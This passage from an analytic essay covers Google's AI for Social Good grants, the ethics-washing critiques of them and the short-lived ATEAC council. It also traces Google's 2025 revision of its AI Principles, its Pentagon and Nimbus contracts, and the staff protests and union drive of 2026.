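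So the protests alone probably did not produce the program. They probably influenced how Google presented it, and perhaps when. A dated budget or planning document could show whether they also influenced the decision to fund it.

The challenge met neither of the demands in the protesters' letter. Google was still working on Maven when it announced the grants, and the challenge placed no new limit on its military contracts. A company could fund humanitarian AI and still seek military work, as Microsoft did when it bid for JEDI over the objections of people who identified themselves as its employees. The challenge's $25 million was more than both figures Google's managers had given for the company's share of Maven, but only 0.25% of JEDI's maximum value.

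### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call good works that protect a company from criticism "ethics washing". Ben Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines the term as using the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) describes it as treating ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

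The second definition is easier to apply, and it separates the challenge from the AI Principles. Principles can limit what a company sells, as Google's did when it held back a facial recognition service, but a grant to someone else cannot. The challenge is therefore no evidence that Google had accepted limits on its own work, and anyone who cited it as such evidence would be open to the charge. Dean presented the grants and the principles at the same event but did not make that claim.

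Green's definition also requires an attempt to avoid regulation. The launch announcement shows no such attempt, but Google later used the challenge to ask governments for policy changes. Its 2019 report on the applications advises policymakers to consider "more flexible rules around data localization", the requirement that organizations keep data inside a country. It also suggests electricity discounts and faster tax write-offs for the equipment AI runs on, in regions that lack it. These measures might help charities use AI, but they would also help Google, which sells cloud computing.

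*Giving by Taking Away*, by Magalhães and Couldry (2021), is the most direct academic criticism of the challenge. They examined 18 initiatives by Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, using the companies' public statements and patent applications, and concluded that these companies treat social good as something that requires data, works by probability and makes money. They call the wider pattern "data colonialism", in which companies turn human life into data they can profit from, and so gain the power to define social problems as well as to solve them.

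For evidence about the challenge, Magalhães and Couldry cite a passage in Google's report on the difficulty of collecting data from vulnerable people, whom Google describes as often "highly sensitive to privacy". They object that Google treats the lack of data as a barrier, asks funders and governments to help overcome it, and mentions privacy only in passing. A poor or displaced person may have good reasons for staying out of a database, and Google gives those reasons little weight in the passage.

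But they go too far in saying that Google leaves out the views of the people it wants to help. Elsewhere in the same report, Google tells organizations to discuss risks with "affected populations" and to test their ideas with the communities concerned. Their argument about profit is also weaker for the challenge than for other programs. They argue that all 18 initiatives serve as marketing, but their examples of more direct gain, such as patents and data from donations, come from outside the challenge. They also left purely environmental projects out of their sample because they were interested in data about people, and their argument about data colonialism hardly applies to projects such as recording whales.

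Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against the opposite mistake of "ethics bashing", her term for dismissing ethics itself as a cover for bad behavior because companies have used it that way. She is defending moral philosophy rather than corporate charity, but a similar caution applies here, because Google's reasons for funding a project don't show whether it was worth doing.

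The best reply to the charge of ethics washing is that the projects can be useful whatever Google's motives were. Its executives may have wanted good publicity while its engineers wanted to do useful work, but a flood warning helps a family in Patna either way. SiliconANGLE's *Google to fund AI ‘social good’ projects with $25M in grants* (2018) observed that the grants might look like public relations and that many Google employees sincerely hoped to use AI for good. Magalhães and Couldry agree that saving some lives is better than saving none, but they ask whether something other than AI would have saved more. They suggest that Facebook might have done better to fund local suicide hotlines than to build software that detects suicidal posts.

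That question applies to the challenge too. In another essay in the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Green argues that good intentions are not enough, and that data scientists should measure what their tools do in practice and be open to solutions without technology. Google's reviewers did compare AI with simpler software, as the legal-help example shows. But the money was for AI projects, so applicants whose problem was best solved by more lawyers or hotline staff had to look for funding elsewhere.

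## The ethics council, the grants and the revised principles, 2019 to 2026

Between the challenge's application deadline in January 2019 and its awards in May, Google tried to bring outsiders into decisions about its own AI through a new body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC). Unlike the challenge's reviewers, who judged other organizations' proposals, the council was to advise on what Google itself should do.

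### The nine-day ethics council

Walker (2019) announced the council on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. It would consider the most complex questions that arose under the AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned four meetings that year, starting in April, and a published report summarizing the discussions. Walker gave the council no power to stop a project and did not commit Google to following its advice, so it fell well short of the independent review that EFF had asked for in 2018. Still, until then only people who worked for Google or its parent had taken part in the company's ethics reviews.

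The ethics council had eight members. Alessandro Acquisti was a privacy economist, Luciano Floridi a philosopher of digital ethics and Bubacarr Bah a mathematician. Joanna Bryson studied AI ethics, and De Kai worked on language technology. William Burns had been US deputy secretary of state. Employees objected to the other two members, Dyan Gibbens and Kay Coles James.

Gibbens ran Trumbull, a company that develops autonomous systems for the defense industry, which made her a contentious choice so soon after Maven, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, caused much more anger. She had tweeted against the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity. In an open letter on 1 April, employees called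 her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and asked Google to remove her, according to *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019). By that evening, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed the letter.

Acquisti had already turned down his seat. He tweeted, without mentioning James, that he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for his work on fairness and rights. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted" in "the current environment".

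Google defended the membership briefly, saying the council would provide "diverse perspectives". There were other arguments for it. Whether the police should use facial recognition is a political question as well as a technical one, and Google's products affect people of all political views. Advisers who all shared the staff's politics could miss objections that many users would raise, and a Republican administration would have little reason to trust them. James would also have held only one of the eight seats, and the council could only give advice. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google had picked James and Gibbens to appease its right-wing critics. Pichai met President Trump around the time of the announcement.

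The letter's signers thought James's views were incompatible with the council's task. Some AI systems misidentify transgender people. A council on fairness would have to advise Google on how seriously to take such errors, and the signers doubted that someone who opposed legal protection for transgender people could give that advice. They wanted Google to give representatives of vulnerable communities a central role instead.

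Political balance is a good reason to appoint conservatives, but it doesn't explain why Google chose James. Google could have looked for a conservative who knew about AI or privacy, and Walker mentioned neither when describing James. But Burns had no evident AI expertise either, and the letter did not ask Google to remove him, so the protest was mainly about James's views. By ending the whole council, Google also lost the advice of members the letter had not opposed.

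### The 20 grantees

The end of ATEAC did not delay the challenge. On 7 May 2019, at its annual developer conference, Google named 20 grantees from 2,602 applicants in 119 countries. The grants averaged $1.25 million. Nine of the grantees were American, although a third of the applications came from the United States. The English-only application form may have favored Americans, but with so few grantees the difference could also be due to chance.

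Fuller told VentureBeat that, based on earlier Google.org contests, she expected some ideas to fail, others to work only for the organization that had them, and several to "really hit it out of the park". Google.org would look to give the last group more support.

Fondation MSF, a French foundation linked to Médecins Sans Frontières, wanted to help clinics in poor areas prescribe the right antibiotic. In a common laboratory test, staff grow a patient's bacteria on a dish that holds small paper disks, each soaked in a different drug. A wide clear ring around a disk means the drug has stopped the bacteria from growing. Many hospitals lack the expertise to interpret the rings, so the foundation planned a smartphone app that could interpret them from a photograph. It later released the app as Antibiogo.

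WattTime, an American nonprofit, planned to estimate power plants' emissions from satellite images, so the public would not have to rely on monitors at the plants. This work grew into Climate TRACE, a coalition that publishes estimates of emissions from individual power plants, factories and other sources around the world.

Crisis Text Line, which offers counseling by text message, proposed using language-analysis software to match people in crisis with counselors and shorten their wait. In January 2022 the organization drew criticism for sharing anonymized conversation records with Loris, a for-profit company it had helped found, which sold customer-service software. It ended the arrangement within days. The dispute was not about the project Google had funded, but it shows a limit of Google's ethics check. Applicants certified only that their proposed project fitted the AI Principles, so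 the check did not cover other uses of the same sensitive data.

Google has said more about what the grantees worked on than about how much good they did. In 2022 it credited its program with helping groups to monitor air quality, develop new antimicrobial substances and improve the mental health of LGBTQ+ youth, according to Kahn (2022), in *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN*, but none of these examples comes with a measured result. The air quality example matches a grant to Makerere University in Uganda, which was tracking pollution in Kampala, and the mental health example matches one to the Trevor Project, which wanted to judge the suicide risk of young people who contacted it. The antimicrobial example may be a garbled reference to another grantee, Fondation MSF, whose app helps doctors choose among existing antibiotics.

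### What Google learned from the applications

Google published its review of the applications, *Accelerating social good with artificial intelligence*, in September 2019. It found that access to data varied by field. Hospitals and schools already collect records, so applicants in health and education mostly needed permission to use them. Applicants working on disasters had a harder problem. Satellite images are plentiful, but disasters are rare, and training a model to recognize earthquake damage requires many images in which people have labeled the damaged buildings.

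Google's example of a solution came from the US Defense Department, which was working with Carnegie Mellon University and the company CrowdAI to release 700,000 labeled satellite images of buildings before and after eight types of disaster. Rescuers could use a model trained on these images to find a safe route and the worst-hit areas. The example is striking so soon after the Maven protests, because software that finds collapsed buildings in overhead images uses much the same methods as software that finds vehicles in drone footage. But it is consistent with the AI Principles, in which Google had said it would keep working with the military on search and rescue.

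Even applicants with good data often had no plan for using the results. Several wanted to map disaster damage in real time but had not arranged for any relief organization to receive the maps. Google contrasted these proposals with that of the American University of Beirut, a grantee that was using machine learning to work out when farmers should irrigate. The university already had ties with local farming associations and planned to send irrigation schedules to farmers through a phone app.

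Google concluded that organizations "want to prioritize responsibility but don't know how". Some applicants had detailed plans for testing their models for bias and protecting personal information. Others agreed that responsibility mattered but had no plan for it. Many struggled with practical questions, such as how to get meaningful consent from people who move often or have little experience with computers. The few who had thought about misuse proposed limiting who could use their models, for instance to a list of approved users.

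This finding suggests that the box applicants ticked was a weak safeguard, because an organization could sincerely promise to follow the principles without knowing what that required. Google seems to have recognized this problem, since it advised other funders to set up an "ongoing mechanism" for reviewing ethical concerns with grantees, which would catch problems that appear only after a project has begun.

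### Later grant programs

Google.org continued to fund AI projects but stopped using the name AI for Social Good for its main grant calls. In September 2022 it offered another $25 million, under the name AI for the Global Goals, for work on the United Nations' development goals. Google employees would help some of the chosen organizations for up to six months. Google told Kahn that it had assisted more than 50 organizations since 2018.

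In 2024 Google announced "AI Collaboratives", in which Google.org funds several organizations to work on one problem together. This approach fits another finding from 2019, when more than 30 applicants proposed using AI against crop pests and Google suggested that they share images and code instead of each starting from nothing. Google said its funding for AI projects of this kind came to more than $200 million over five years, a total that probably includes the original challenge. Google kept giving long after the Maven protests ended, whatever part they played in the first $25 million.

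James Manyika, the senior vice president who presented the 2022 program, had joined Google that January to oversee the effect of its technology on society. In 2020 the company had fired Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, after refusing to let her publish a paper on the risks of large language models. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter. Manyika told Kahn the company could perhaps have handled her departure differently, and said Google's internal debates about ethics were more serious than outsiders realized. Three years later he helped explain a major change in Google's ethics policy.

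### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google published a new version of its AI Principles without the pledges on weapons and surveillance (AFP, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). The 2018 version had ruled out technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The new version has general commitments instead. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, lists human oversight and respect for international law and human rights among them.

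Under the 2018 wording, for example, Google would have had to refuse to build software that ranks targets for a commander if the software's principal purpose was to "directly facilitate injury", however careful the commander was. Under the new wording, Google could accept the work if a person approved each strike and the strikes were lawful.

The surveillance clause mattered for a different reason, which is that it covered some legal surveillance. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who explained that US agencies can lawfully buy commercial data about Americans and analyze it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance. Google could once have refused to help on the ground that this violated accepted norms. A promise to respect human rights might still give it a reason to refuse, but a less specific one.

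Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They pointed to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should therefore work together on AI that "supports national security". When AFP asked about the missing pledges, a Google spokesperson referred the news agency to this post, which does not mention them.

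The argument from competition supports working with democratic armed forces, which the 2018 principles already allowed, but it does not explain why Google had to give up its limits on that work. Alex Turner, a research scientist who later left Google DeepMind over its military contracts, argues similarly in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that companies can work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand from the Trump administration. Google could answer that a supplier with strict conditions may lose the contract. That happened to Anthropic, a rival AI company, in February 2026, when it insisted on limits to the Pentagon's use of its models. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

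According to Turner, Hassabis insisted that Google's principles "haven't changed". Google had removed two explicit prohibitions from the text, so his claim is wrong about the wording, though it is defensible if he meant the general aim of doing more good than harm.

### Military contracts after the revision

Google had taken on controversial government work before it changed the principles. In 2021 it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google says the contract is "not directed at" highly sensitive or classified military work. But *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that leaked training materials showed Israel's Ministry of Defense could use Google's AI tools, including face detection. Google fired more than two dozen employees after protests against Nimbus in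 2024.

Google's work for the Pentagon grew quickly after the revision. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google and three other companies to develop AI for national security (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Reuters reported that each agreement was worth up to $200 million. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff that ran on Google's Gemini model. The platform grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million in six months (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

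Google continued its internal ethics reviews. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, even though its entry had been successful. The withdrawal followed an ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google could therefore still turn down weapons work without a published rule against it, but outsiders no longer had a rule to hold it to.

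On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Under the contract, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right under the contract to veto lawful government decisions.

Lawyers found these safeguards weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI pointed out in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that "should not" creates no enforceable duty, unlike "shall not". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, added that "appropriate" oversight need not mean that a person decides whether to fire once the system has identified a target. Google also agreed to adjust its models' safety filters at the government's request, according to The Decoder's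 *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

The organizers of a staff letter said that Google had proposed stronger language that would have prevented such uses, while the Pentagon pressed for "all lawful uses", Space War reported. According to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google defended the result by saying that it was giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models on standard terms, for work such as logistics, translation and cybersecurity. Google had made a similar distinction between general-purpose and custom-built tools in 2018. A general-purpose model might also have passed the old weapons clause, since injuring people is not its principal purpose. This makes it hard to tell whether the 2025 revision was necessary for the deal or only made the deal easier to defend.

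On 1 May the Defense Department, now called the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts' limits, and asked for their full text by 20 July (Warren, 2026).

### The staff protests of 2026

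More than 600 employees had signed the letter to Pichai by the day Google made the deal. They argued that Google could not monitor what the military did on classified networks, so the only way to be sure of avoiding harm was to refuse all classified work. Their demand went further than the 2018 letter, which had asked Google to rule out "warfare technology" but not classified work as such.

The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May, compared with more than 4,000 in 2018, and Google kept the contract. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organize. Google could also point out that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted similar terms. Some employees had not heard of the letter or even of the deal, which Google had not announced to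 them.

Several people resigned instead. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left in June. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have little knowledge of how the Pentagon used its AI and no control over that use. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts against its AI Principles and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns.

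Sofia Liguori's resignation, also in October, is the most relevant to AI for Social Good. She worked on a DeepMind team that looked for beneficial uses of AI, and her own project aimed to cut carbon emissions by routing electricity more efficiently. She told Breese that she had come to think of this work as "building the nice face of the devil", because her team discussed doing good without mentioning Nimbus. This is the ethics-washing charge made by someone who had done such work herself, though it is one employee's judgment and does not show that Google set up the team for that purpose. Liguori spoke out despite a lifetime ban on disparaging the company, and in November Google told its UK staff that it would not enforce the ban against former employees.

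Other DeepMind employees are trying to gain more power by forming a union. On 12 November two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind said it respected employees' right to choose and had acted in good faith. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that a vote was coming soon and that the union would represent about 1,200 people in London. Its organizers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately. A right negotiated with a union would be harder for Google to withdraw than the policy employees asked for in 2018, which the company could later rewrite on its own.
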